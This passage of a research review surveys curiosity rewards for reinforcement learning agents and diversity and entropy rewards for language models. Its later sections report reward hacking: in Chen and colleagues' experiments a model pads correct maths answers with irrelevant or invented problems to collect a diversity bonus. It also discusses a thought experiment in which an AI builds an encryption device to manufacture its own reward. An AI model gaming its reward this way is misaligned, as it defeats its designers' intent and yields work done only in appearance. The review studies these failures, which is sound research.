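| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Aleatoric mapping agent | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise reduced exploration least for Learning Progress Monitoring, but without noise that method explored less than the ensemble, at 76.5% against 91.2%. Inverse-dynamics features did almost as well as the ensemble without noise. With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring led the ensemble by six percentage points, but that lead is uncertain because there were only five runs per method and its own results varied by about 15 points from run to run. On these figures, a designer who expects little noise would do better with the ensemble. The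 collapse of inverse-dynamics features under noise is too large to attribute to chance, and it is what one would expect when the agent itself triggers the noise.

The aleatoric mapping agent did badly even without noise, although it had done well in its designers' own grids. A method's ranking evidently depends heavily on the environment, and perhaps on how carefully each team tunes its rivals' methods.

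In Atari games, the researchers made the idle actions return random photographs. Learning Progress Monitoring's score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. A rival method with the best score in ordinary Space Invaders dropped to zero. In Montezuma's Revenge, Learning Progress Monitoring began to score meaningfully within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed about 50 million. In a grid with deadly lava, the intrinsic curiosity module did about as well as Learning Progress Monitoring.

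### Conditional information gain

An ensemble reward can pay several times for the same discovery. Joseph and colleagues' agent plans by imagining sequences of 15 steps inside its world model. If the five models disagree about one junction, a plan that passes it ten times collects the bonus ten times, although the first real visit might settle the matter. Their conditional information gain reward deducts what earlier steps in the plan would already reveal:

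reward for a step = log(disagreement + noise level − overlap with earlier steps)

The agent estimates the noise level from the errors that remain when it averages the models' predictions. The overlap is large when the models disagree in the same way as at an earlier step. If the disagreement is 4 and the noise level is 1, the first visit earns log(5), or about 1.6. An exact repeat has an overlap of 3.2, so it earns log(1.8), or about 0.6.

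In MultiRoom without noise, an agent with this reward reached the goal about ten times as often as one with plain disagreement. It also beat plain disagreement in all three noisy grid games, and in the noisy maze for the four-legged robot, its coverage was nearly as high as without noise. It had the best average score over all twelve tasks, but in the hardest grid game without noise, it did worse than a method that rewards spreading out over many different states.

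The resistance to noise seems to come from the ensemble rather than the new terms. Joseph and colleagues found no clear effect when they removed the noise level from the formula in the robot maze. Removing the overlap term slowed exploration.

Conditional information gain did less well in a broader comparison. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 24 different intrinsic rewards and measured how useful the resulting world models were for later tasks. Across nine settings, the average gain was 19.8% for plain disagreement, 17.7% for simple prediction error and 10.7% for conditional information gain. The study didn't measure resistance to noise, so it doesn't contradict the results in the noisy mazes, but it suggests that a more refined estimate of uncertainty doesn't necessarily produce a better world model.

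### Gradient-momentum coupling

Blad and colleagues look for learning inside the network instead of in its errors. When a network trains on an observation, each of its weights receives a gradient, a number that gives the direction and strength of the push on that weight. Momentum is a running average of recent gradients. The reward compares the two:

coupling = (1/√d) × Σ |gradient × momentum| / scale

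The sum runs over all d weights, and the scale corrects for some weights receiving much larger gradients than others. When a model guesses 0.5 for a fair coin, heads push the guess up and tails push it down. These pushes cancel in the running average, so the momentum and the reward are both close to zero. In the corridor, every walk pushes the weights the same way until the model has learned the bend.

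In the first experiment, a selection policy chose which of four groups of pictures an image classifier would train on next. The groups' labels were 0%, 50%, 67% and 75% random. When the policy was rewarded for prediction error, it strongly favoured the noisiest group, and the classifier's loss over the whole of training was 23% higher than with random selection. When it was rewarded for gradient-momentum coupling instead, it chose the groups almost equally often, and the loss was only 1% lower than with random selection.

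In another version, every label was arbitrary but fixed, so the classifier could learn them all. On handwritten digits, selecting examples by prediction error gave a loss 8% below that of random selection, compared with 4% below for gradient-momentum coupling. On small colour photographs, neither method differed from random selection by more than about 1%. Protecting against noise can therefore make selection less effective when there is no noise.

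The clearest benefit came in MultiRoom. Blad and colleagues replaced the prediction error in the intrinsic curiosity module with the coupling score and changed nothing else. They ran each version 50 times, with two, three, four and six rooms. The advantage of the new score grew with the number of rooms. With six, the original module did hardly better than an agent with no intrinsic reward, while the modified one still solved the task. The modified agent also turned less and moved forward more, which fits the explanation that unpredictable views held the original agent back. Blad and colleagues did not include Learning Progress Monitoring in this test, so there is no direct comparison between it and the coupling score.

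### What the noise tests leave out

Most of the noise added in these experiments consists of fresh random pixels, colours or photographs, independent of everything before them and irrelevant to the task. Real distractions often have more structure. The light in a room, for example, changes slowly over a day and may push a network's weights in one direction for longer than the period over which gradient-momentum coupling averages. Blad and colleagues state that their method needs unlearnable input to have no such lasting direction. Learning Progress Monitoring has a similar problem with a screen whose static gradually fades. The current error would be smaller than the expected earlier one, so the agent would earn reward for an improvement it had not made.

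An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat something that is slow to learn as noise. Blad and colleagues point out that a network's error can stay flat for a long time and then drop suddenly. During the flat stretch, a reward based on falling error is zero, just as it is for static, and an aleatoric mapping agent may already have attributed the error to noise. Gradient-momentum coupling could in principle detect changes inside the network before the error falls, but Blad and colleagues say their experiments do not include such a case.

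Noise mixed with a useful signal is even harder to handle. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. A model that moves its guess from 0.5 to the correct 0.6 lowers its average squared error from 0.25 to 0.24. But its error on a single toss is now 0.16 for heads and 0.36 for tails, a difference twenty times as large as the improvement. It takes roughly a hundred tosses for the improvement to match the typical chance variation in the average. An agent that quickly gives up on noisy places would never learn that the coin is biased.

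In most of the tests, an agent loses nothing by quickly giving up on the action that triggers the noise, because that action has no other use. The robot arm's button puzzle is an exception, because the trigger is also a useful move. There, conditional information gain fell behind a simpler reward, which multiplies ensemble disagreement by novelty within the episode. Across all twelve tasks, that simpler reward had done worse than disagreement alone.

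## Does paying for learning instead of surprise solve the problem?

Rewards for learning, such as the one in Learning Progress Monitoring, remove most of the attraction of a coin toss or a screen of static. But an agent that maximises such a reward might still learn less than it could have, or learn a lot that is of no use to anyone. Schmidhuber, who has argued for rewards of this kind since 1991, thinks that one measure of learning, compression progress, explains curiosity as well as the appeal of science, art and jokes.

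### Interest as progress in compression

To compress data is to find a shorter description from which a computer can rebuild it exactly. A million alternating zeros and ones shrink to a very short program. A million tosses of a fair coin don't shrink at all. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), Schmidhuber proposes that an agent should store everything it observes and keep looking for shorter descriptions of it. Data is more beautiful to an observer, in his sense, the more regularity that observer can find in it. But "known beauty is boring", so he defines interestingness as the rate at which beauty increases. For an agent that has just improved its compressor,

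compression progress = bits needed by the old compressor − bits needed by the new one

Both compressors have to encode the same stored history, so the difference comes entirely from the improvement.

Suppose an agent studies three strings of 1,000 bits each, with invented figures for their compressed lengths. The first string alternates, and the agent already knows the rule, so it needs 20 bits both before and after further study. The second records coin tosses and takes 1,000 bits both times. The agent makes no progress on either string, so it earns no reward. The third contains the binary digits of the square root of 2. It looks random at first and takes 1,000 bits, but once the agent discovers the rule it needs only 100, which earns a one-time reward of 900 bits. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber describes curiosity as a desire for data with a regularity that the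 observer did not yet know.

*Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (Schmidhuber, 2010) lists four parts that an agent rewarded for learning needs: a world model or compressor, a learning algorithm that improves the model, a reward that measures the improvement, and a separate reinforcement learner that chooses actions expected to bring more of that reward. The reinforcement learner can cause problems because it will pursue whatever source of improvement yields the most reward, whether or not the designer intended it.

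### The alarm and the display

Viteri and colleagues test rewards for surprise and rewards for learning on the same imaginary machine. They assume the agent maximises its reward perfectly, so any fault in its behaviour must come from the reward.

The machine has a display and an alarm that will ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. The agent first makes an irrevocable choice to inspect or play. If it inspects, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and the display then stays off for good. If it plays, it doesn't get this information, but the display stays on, and each press of a button sets a digit and produces one of two colours at random. The agent knows the odds of the colours from the start, so it learns nothing from the display. Display steps alternate with alarm checks, when the agent can observe whether the alarm is ringing, whichever option it chose. Initially,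 the chance that the alarm never rings is one half. The chance that it rings at the first check is one quarter, at the second one eighth, and so on.

To compare what two policies learn, Viteri and colleagues ask whether a program could turn one agent's records into records the other might have collected. The program may toss coins, but it isn't told whether or when the alarm will ring, and it must succeed in every possible case. It can easily turn an inspecting agent's records into exactly the kind a playing agent would have, by copying the alarm checks and tossing coins to make up the colours.

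The reverse fails. A playing agent's record lacks the startup answer. As long as the alarm stays silent, it might ring later or never, and no finite wait rules out either. The program can only guess, and will be wrong half the time. If an agent inspects with probability s, the smallest error that a program can guarantee in every case is

error = (1 − s) / 2

which is zero for an agent that always inspects and one half for an agent that never does. By this standard inspecting is strictly better, because it loses nothing that playing could teach.

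### Why three rewards favour playing

The expected surprise and information gain at each step follow from the paper's formulas, in bits:

| Step | Surprise, inspect | Surprise, play | Information gain, inspect | Information gain, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First display step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First alarm check | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Second display step | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
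| Second alarm check | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| All steps, without end | 3 | unlimited | 2 | 2 |

Inspecting adds only the startup answer, which brings no extra surprise. An agent that inspects receives the answer and a random colour, 2 bits in total, while an agent that plays receives 2 bits of noise. After that, the display yields 1 bit of surprise each time the agent uses it. Inspecting also reduces later surprise, because the agent then knows whether the alarm will ring. Playing therefore yields at least as much surprise at every step, so an agent that maximises surprise never inspects, however patient it is.

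Empowerment leads to the same choice for another reason. It rewards an agent for its control over future observations, measured as the largest number of bits its actions could transmit to a later observation. With the display on, the agent can choose between two digits, which gives it 1 bit of control at each display step, but it can't influence the alarm. An agent that plays therefore averages half a bit per step, and an agent that inspects averages zero. Viteri and colleagues define control only in terms of a sequence of actions fixed in advance and the last observation that follows, so their result doesn't cover versions in which the agent can adjust its plan along the way.

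The count bonus favours variety. The machine has four possible observations, and the bonus for each is 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has seen it. After inspecting, the agent sees the same blank observation at almost every step, so its bonus keeps shrinking. An agent that plays spreads its visits over several observations, which keeps each count lower. Over 10,000 steps, inspecting earns a total of about 200, while pressing the same button every time earns about 337. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection. If the run never ends, all policies earn an infinite total, so the bonus cannot rank them.

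An agent that maximises information gain gets no reward from the display. It chooses to inspect if it discounts later rewards even slightly or has a fixed number of steps, because inspecting brings the information sooner. As the table shows, both policies eventually collect the same 2 bits, since a long silence leaves a playing agent almost sure that the alarm will never ring. An agent that maximises only the total over an endless run therefore has no reason to prefer inspecting.

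How serious this tie is depends on the standard of comparison. After 20 silent checks, a playing agent puts the chance of a later alarm at about one in a million, so for most purposes it has learned the answer. Viteri and colleagues still count its error as one half because they consider the worst case, and some possible alarm always rings later than the agent has waited. A designer who trusts the starting probabilities could reasonably regard the two policies as equally good in the long run.

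### Three bits in stages or four at once

Information gain is one of several ways to measure how much an agent's beliefs change. Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed two others in 2013. The absolute measure adds up how much the probability of each hypothesis has moved:

absolute change = Σ |p(h) − q(h)|

where q is the probability before the observation and p the probability after it, as in the formula for information gain. The Hellinger measure adds up the squared changes in the square roots of these probabilities. Both seem sensible, and agents that maximise either one choose to inspect the alarm, even without discounting.

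Viteri and colleagues then construct a case where both measures fail. Four fair coins determine which of sixteen equally likely worlds the agent is in. One button reveals all four coins at once. The other reveals the first three, one after the other, and never the fourth. Again the first press is final. Without discounting, the totals are:

| Reward | All four at once | Three in stages |
|---|---|---|
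| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Squared change | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger change | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute change | 1.88 | 3.00 |

An agent that maximises the Hellinger or the absolute measure chooses to learn less. When it finds out all four coins at once, the probability of the true world rises from 1/16 to 1, and the other fifteen worlds together lose the same amount. The absolute change is 2 × 15/16, or about 1.88. When it finds out a single coin, it rules out half of the remaining worlds. Those worlds lose a total probability of one half and the others gain the same amount, so the absolute change is 1. The agent therefore earns 3 by finding out three coins one at a time, which is more than it earns by finding out all four at once. No single update can earn more than 2 on the absolute measure, however much the agent learns from it, so the agent gains by splitting its discoveries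 into smaller updates.

Information gain and squared change avoid this because each is the expected increase in a single score of how concentrated the agent's beliefs are. The increases add up to the difference between the last score and the first, however the beliefs change in between. The other two measures work more like a car's odometer, which also counts detours. An agent rewarded by either one makes the wrong choice even with discounting, as long as each step's reward is weighted at least nine tenths as much as the one before.

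### When information gain is provably sound

Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain can never overlook an improvement in exploration under these conditions:

- The agent considers a finite number of possible worlds, with finitely many actions and observations.
- It gives every one of those worlds some probability from the start.
- It updates its beliefs exactly, by the rules of probability.
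- It adds up its information gain without discounting.

If one policy then learns strictly more than another, in the sense of the record-copying test, its total information gain is strictly higher, and so is its total squared change. The proof relies on the smallest starting probability, which limits how far the worst case can be from the average. For example, if there are sixteen equally likely worlds and the average error is 0.001, the error in any one world is at most 0.016. The proof doesn't cover the alarm, which has infinitely many possible delays with ever smaller probabilities and so has no smallest probability. Another theorem extends the guarantee to some infinite sets of worlds, but only if every sequence of worlds in the set has a subsequence that converges to a world in the set.

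The last condition is hard to reconcile with the alarm example, where the agent inspects only if it discounts or has a deadline. But discounting can also cause failures. Suppose an agent can press only one of two buttons. One reveals 1 bit immediately, and the other reveals that bit and a second one, both after ten steps. If each step reduces the value of a reward by a tenth, the 2 later bits are worth 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.7, so the agent takes the single bit. No single way of weighing time is right for both examples.

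Sometimes no policy can learn everything, whatever the reward. If a machine reveals one of two unknown bits on the first press and then stops working, the agent has to give up one bit to learn the other.

Viteri and colleagues also construct a reward that works for any set of worlds, finite or infinite. It directly measures how badly the agent's records reproduce those of other policies, and subtracts a weighted sum of these errors from 1. But they prove that no algorithm can compute such a score in general. In restricted versions with three-step policies and sets of four or eight worlds, one form of it did better than squared change in 18 of 22 cases, with two ties and two losses. This is weak evidence for using the reward in practice, because they designed the presentation after looking at these cases and an earlier benchmark had produced no wins.

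All of these results are about an agent that optimises perfectly and has a correct list of possible worlds. A neural network that learns from images has no such list, and methods for that setting only approximate information gain. The theorems show what an agent would be aiming for, but they don't establish how close a trained agent would come to it.

Compression progress doesn't use the list, and loses some of the protection it provides. In another example, a machine has two buttons. One reveals an unknown bit about the world and the other tosses a coin. Whichever the agent presses first, the machine repeats the result forever. Either way, the agent records a long run of identical symbols, so without information about which button is which, a compressor has no basis for rating one record above the other. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any ideal compressor fixed in advance, under at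 least one of the two possible wirings, an agent can maximise its compression progress by pressing the coin button. They don't show that every optimal policy presses it, and the result no longer follows if the compressor is given the wiring.

### Making puzzles in order to solve them

A more damaging objection is that an agent could manufacture its own learning progress. Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, reports a thought experiment by Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a small random number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Suppose an n-bit seed produces a sequence of 2ⁿ bits, so a 30-bit seed produces about a billion. An agent that doesn't know the seed, and is too slow to try all the possibilities, has to store the whole sequence. If it then looks up the seed, it can rebuild the sequence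 from just the seed and the generator, so it earns almost a billion bits of compression progress for something Looks says most people would find very uninteresting.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raised a similar objection with Schmidhuber at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where Schmidhuber had proposed compression progress as a goal for advanced AI. Schmidhuber expected an AI with this goal to do science and make art. Yudkowsky answered that it could achieve more compression progress by building a device that encrypts streams of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. MIRI's *AI Alignment* gives the transcript of a 2016 Stanford talk in which Yudkowsky retold the exchange.

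The agent could run such a device like this:

1. The device picks a random key of 256 bits and uses it to encrypt a stream of a million ones.
2. The agent records the result, which looks like noise and takes a million bits to store.
3. The device reveals the key.
4. The agent replaces its record with the key and a short note that the original was all ones, and collects nearly a million bits of reward.
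5. The device picks a new key and starts again.

The agent earns a reward in every cycle because it is rewarded when its stored history shrinks but faces no penalty when new data makes the history longer. After each cycle, it has added at least 256 bits to its records and learned only an old key. Viteri and colleagues note that each reward compares two compressors on a different history, so the rewards need not add up to any overall change.

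Yudkowsky used the story to argue more broadly that someone who proposes a goal tends to imagine attractive ways of achieving it, while a capable optimiser searches many more options and may find a maximum that its designer never considered. Both objections are thought experiments. An agent in an Atari game can't build an encryption device, but an agent that can write and run code could make an encryption program in a few lines.

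Looks offers two replies. The first is that learning the seed brings little or no progress if the agent has enough computing power, because a short program can try every seed until one fits the start of the sequence. If only the length of a program counts, the agent can compress the sequence to roughly n bits without being told the seed, so learning it adds nothing. If the logarithm of the running time counts too, the gain is at most about log n, or 5 bits for a 30-bit seed. But Schmidhuber intended compression progress for agents with limited computing power, and Looks concedes that the problem remains for them.

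His second reply is to weight progress by the importance of the data, so that compressing books or pictures of faces would be rewarded but compressing pseudorandom sequences would not. This answers Rayhawk's example, but it requires the designer to decide in advance what is worth knowing, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

Exact information gain is a stronger defence. Over a fixed list of hypotheses, an agent's expected total gain can't exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs. For the alarm that limit is 2 bits, whatever the agent does or builds. Once the agent knows how the encryption device works, each new key is another run of coin tosses and earns no reward. But the agent can only learn about hypotheses on the list, and its curiosity eventually runs out. If the designer keeps adding hypotheses, including ones about the next key, the limit disappears and the device can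 produce reward again.

A reward that falls when predictions get worse gives some protection without a list. Under Learning Progress Monitoring, an agent would gain reward when the key made the stream predictable and lose about as much when a new key made it unpredictable again, so the rewards should roughly cancel over many rounds. The experiments with that method did not include such a device, so this follows only from the formula.

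A designer also can't just withhold reward for data the agent produced, because a chemist who mixes two substances creates the observations that the theory then explains. What the chemist learns applies to other samples, whereas an old encryption key is useful only for the stream it encrypted. A reward could test for this difference by measuring improvement on observations the agent had no part in producing, but someone would have to supply those observations and keep them out of the agent's reach.

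### Learnable but pointless

Even without manufactured puzzles, the world contains more learnable things than any agent has time for. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware in slightly new ways. Each arrangement is a task it can get better at, so a reward for learning progress never gives it a reason to stop.

Their remedy is to ask a language model what people would find interesting. The system first measures learning progress on each task as the recent change in the agent's success rate. It then gives the language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others would be worth learning next. If the model labels a task boring, the system divides that task's chance of being selected for training by a thousand.

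The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researchers counted 15 of the game's tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. They added 90 boring tasks, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. They also used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and a simulated kitchen with no fixed task list, where the language model invented tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The figures are medians over ten runs.

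| Training tasks chosen by | Crafter, interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Crafter, interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | BabyAI, tasks learned | Kitchen, tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | 9 | 55 | 4 | 2 |
| Learning progress and language model | 14 | 82 | 8 | 13 |

In Crafter, learning progress alone made a large difference because it steered the agent away from the impossible tasks, though not from repetitive ones like collecting one more piece of wood. With the language model, the agent learned nearly all the interesting tasks and more tasks overall, so the time it saved on repetition helped it learn other tasks.

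The kitchen result is harder to interpret because the other two methods drew their tasks from a random generator, and most of those tasks were too difficult. The language model's advantage may come mostly from proposing tasks that the agent could do. In Crafter, the researchers decided which tasks were boring, and the model only had to recognise near-copies. It also coped when the filler tasks were combinations of other tasks or the same task under a different name. These tests show that a language model can spot redundancy, but they are weaker evidence that it can recognise a worthwhile task that nobody has thought of before.

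Zhang and colleagues expect the judge to fail if something optimises against it. A system trained to invent tasks that the language model rates as interesting might learn to produce tasks that only sound interesting. The researchers suggest regularly correcting the judge with human ratings. Their experiments did not test this danger, because no component was trained to get high ratings from the judge.

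Herrmann and Schmidhuber object to the idea of using a language model to choose what an agent learns next. The model estimates what a person would want to learn, but an artificial agent has different knowledge and learns differently, so it might learn more from another task. A language model also has no special access to what it could itself learn from, and in fields that people haven't explored, its training data may contain little that helps it judge.

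Part of the problem may be that *OMNI* measures learning progress on each task separately, so getting better at collecting three pieces of wood counts in full even if the agent can already collect two. Compression progress over the whole history would probably reward this improvement less, since an agent that has one skill needs few extra bits to describe the other. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their judge with such a measure.

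### Novel and learnable

Researchers who study open-ended systems, meaning systems that go on producing new things indefinitely, have tried to write learnability into the definition. In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed that a system is open-ended for a given observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable, a framing that Herrmann and Schmidhuber take up. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting the system's product at time T from everything it produced up to time t. The two conditions are then roughly:

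- Novelty: for any t and any later T, there is a still later product that is harder to predict from time t.
- Learnability: for any T, L(t, T) gets smaller as t moves closer to T, so a longer history always helps.

Television static fails the learnability condition, because earlier frames never help to predict later ones. But the conditions don't exclude all noise. A counter that moves up or down by one at random every second meets both. The best prediction of a future reading is the latest one, and the average squared error after k seconds is k, so readings further in the future are harder to predict. A longer history always reduces the error, but only because it includes a more recent reading. The observer never learns anything about how the counter works. The definition also depends on which observer and which error one chooses, so any judgement about what is worth learning has to be made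 in those choices.

### Interest as expected future progress

An agent knows its compression progress only after it has learned. *Position*, a set of slides by Schmidhuber and Herrmann for a 2026 machine learning conference, therefore defines interestingness as "the expected future compression progress under further engagement". This is close to everyday usage, where people call something interesting because they suspect there is more to find out about it.

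An agent could try to learn to make this forecast from experience, but Herrmann and Schmidhuber give several reasons why that is hard. What is interesting changes as the agent learns, so the correct forecast keeps changing too. Finding out how much the agent would have learned from a task may take a full round of training. And when the agent learns from many examples at once, it is hard to tell which ones helped.

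They turn to mathematics instead. Suppose the agent adds a new object to its compressed history and searches for the shortest program that reproduces both. It may find shorter programs as it spends more computing time. Plotted against time, the shortest length found so far forms a staircase that only goes down, and each step is a discovery. A random object adds no steps, while an object with an internal pattern adds some. The most interesting objects also make the old history easier to describe, as a new physical law might shorten the description of many earlier measurements.

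Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the chance of another step of progress falls exponentially with the time since the last one. Recent progress therefore suggests that more will follow, and an agent that has made none for a long time has reason to move on. The agent should also expect much more progress if it assumes that randomly chosen programs produced its data, with short programs more likely, than if it makes a simpler assumption based on length. Experiments with three very simple kinds of computer showed the same trends.

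The rule holds on average over all the objects that a computer could produce, but a particular object can still be worth studying for longer. An agent that followed the rule strictly might abandon an object just before one of the sudden drops in error that Blad and colleagues describe.

A good forecast of progress would also make the encryption device more attractive. An agent that knows the key is coming can be nearly certain of a million bits of progress, more than it could expect from most real experiments.

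## What do language models do when novelty or surprise is the target?

For a language model that answers questions, the actions are the tokens it writes and an episode is one complete answer. Most of what it could discover lies in answers it has not yet tried, rather than in an environment such as a maze, so developers who want it to explore reward variety in its output. The model can then produce novelty at any moment by writing unusual text.

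### Why developers pay for variety

Rewarding a model only for correct answers makes its answers more alike. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same question. The algorithm scores them, then makes the ones that beat the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose two ways of solving a problem both work, but the model samples only one of them. Training then makes that one more likely and the other even less likely to be sampled next time.

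In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same narrowing when the reward was for general quality. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on everyday requests, using scores from a reward model, a separate network that rates whole answers. The model's win rate on a standard quality test rose from 31.9% to 48.7%, but its average number of distinct answers per open-ended prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. The proportion of different four-word sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%, so the model was expressing fewer ideas in wording that was still varied.

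Narrowing also stops the model from learning. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves that

size of the learning signal ≤ 2 × entropy

where the learning signal is the gradient of the expected reward. If the model always writes the same answer, every attempt in a group gets the same score, none beats the average, and the update changes nothing. In one of Shen's maths runs with GRPO, the entropy had largely run out after about 175 steps, and the test scores levelled off at about the same point. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

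### A right answer with something extra

The most direct remedy is to pay for differences between answers. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, have the model write four answers to each question. An embedding model, a network that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, turns each answer into an arrow of length 1. The training objective is then

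objective = sum of the four task rewards + α × log det(L + I)

Here L is the table of similarities between the arrows, I is the identity matrix, and the determinant (det) grows as the arrows point in more independent directions. The formula gives log 5, or about 1.6, for four identical answers and log 16, or about 2.8, for four answers with nothing in common.

Average distance between answers is a simpler measure of diversity than the determinant, but it favours two tight clusters over an even spread. Suppose four answers are points on a line from 0 to 1. Placing two at each end gives an average distance of 0.67, while spacing all four evenly gives 0.56. Chen and colleagues saw this effect when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit and then asked it 100 times. After ordinary GRPO, it recommended Tokyo 97 times. With a reward for average distance, 85 of the 100 answers were New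 Orleans or Asheville. With the determinant, the model named eleven cities, although 45 of the answers were Budapest.

The determinant also had a loophole, which appeared in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Chen and colleagues first used an outcome reward, which checks only whether the final answer is right. The model learned to solve the problem, state the answer and then add irrelevant text. In one problem, a girl had 70 gold coins and 30 fewer silver coins. The model correctly answered that she had 110 coins in total, then started on a multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five.

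Both parts of the objective encouraged this padding. Once a response contained the right answer, nothing written afterwards could reduce the outcome reward. The diversity term depended on the whole response. There are few ways to subtract 30 from 70, so four correct solutions have similar embeddings unless they end with unrelated text. The bonus was capped, since the logarithm for four answers cannot exceed 2.8, but the model could still earn it by padding.

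Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the question and the response, so that straying from the subject would reduce the bonus. The model got around this by adding text that was only superficially related to the question. When asked how many hours a man called Bobby spends on lunches and breaks, it correctly answered five, then made up and solved a second problem about walking Bobby's dog. The second problem shared a name and a style with the question, which kept the similarity high, but it also made the response different from the others.

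The exploit did not appear when a reward model replaced the outcome check. A reward model scores the whole response, so irrelevant text can lower the quality score even when the answer is right. The diversity term then worked as intended. The model solved 76.3% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 76.8% after ordinary GRPO, and found a right answer within ten attempts for 91.2%, up from 87.9%.

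This evidence is encouraging but limited. The trained model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could write at most 256 tokens per answer, which left little room for more inventive padding. A reward model is also learned, so a stronger language model might find text that the reward model overrates. Chen and colleagues note as a further drawback that many reasoning tasks rely on outcome rewards precisely because these are simple and effective. A simpler fix might be to measure diversity only up to the answer, but the model could then move the padding in front of it.

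The size of the diversity term matters as well as its form. Chen and colleagues varied the weight of the identity matrix in the formula. Reducing it from 1 to 0.1 widens the gap in the diversity term between four identical answers and four unrelated ones from about 1.2 to about 5.9, so differences count roughly five times as much. On a set of general instructions, the model's vocabulary became far more varied, but its average quality score fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

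Li and colleagues multiply the two rewards instead of adding them:

reward = quality × diversity

An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that a trained classifier labels as different in meaning. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two has a diversity of 2/3 and the others have 1. The reward multiplies diversity by quality, so an answer with a quality of zero earns nothing for being unusual. Llama 3.1 8B trained this way gave 5.49 distinct answers per prompt, slightly more than before training, and its win rate reached 55.2%, higher than with GRPO alone. So more variety need not mean lower quality. But multiplication would not by itself close the loophole in the maths problems, because an outcome check still gives full marks to a right answer followed by a question about powers of five.

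### Why one entropy bonus gave opposite results

Entropy bonuses are easy to add, but a weight that works for one set of problems can fail on another. *Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model, includes the bonus among the ideas that failed.

Researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on two sets of problems, giving the bonus for entropy (randomness in the model's outputs) the same weight each time. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the model trained on maths alone, but when it trained on a mixture of maths and programming, entropy rose out of control, which is called entropy explosion. This is probably because the task reward pushes entropy down by favouring answers that work, while the bonus pushes it up, and the final entropy depends on the balance between them. If the task reward pushes less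 strongly on one set of problems, a weight that is too small for the other set can be far too large for this one.

Rastogi and colleagues at Mistral instead let unlikely tokens gain probability slightly faster. GRPO stops raising a token's probability in an update once it has grown by a set fraction, often 20%, so a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The team raised this limit to between 26% and 28%. Unlike a bonus, this doesn't reward randomness itself, because a token gains only if it appears in an answer that scored well. In the small model, a higher limit kept entropy up on maths and let it fall on the mixture.

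Rastogi and colleagues still had to adjust the limit by hand during the main run to keep entropy stable. They also found that instructing the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" raised its entropy and improved exploration. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of training on one or a few graphics processors, lists entropy that collapses and then explodes as a recognisable fault. For Verma's search agent, raising the limit was not enough on its own.

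### Keeping entropy within a range

Shen traces the weakness of ordinary entropy bonuses to the size of a language model's vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, and a model that chose evenly among 100,000 tokens would produce gibberish. Suppose the model gives 90% of its probability to one good token. If the other 10% goes to a single sensible alternative, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If it is spread over 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense in that position, the entropy is 2.13 bits. The bonus is therefore over four times as large for spreading the probability as for keeping one sensible alternative.

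In Shen's analysis, the resulting bias grows with vocabulary size and answer length, and shrinks when there are more correct answers. This is consistent with a simulation with 100,000 possible actions, in which the ordinary bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were correct, but not when only one or five were. This may be why the method works in games and robotics, where there are far fewer choices, but adds little in language models.

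Shen's remedy, called AEnt, has two parts. The first is a clamped bonus, which ignores the least likely quarter or third of the vocabulary and calculates entropy over the remaining tokens. The second adjusts the weight of the bonus during training:

new weight = old weight + step × (shortfall below the floor) − step × (excess above the ceiling)

In one run, the weight increased when entropy fell below 0.15, decreased when entropy rose above 0.24, and otherwise stayed the same. The weight also had a minimum and a maximum, which limited how far a sudden swing in entropy could move it. Some decoding methods also aim for a set level of surprise, but they do so when a finished model generates text.

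Shen compared the methods on six maths tests, using two small models. The averages, in per cent, are:

| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.0 | 61.6 |
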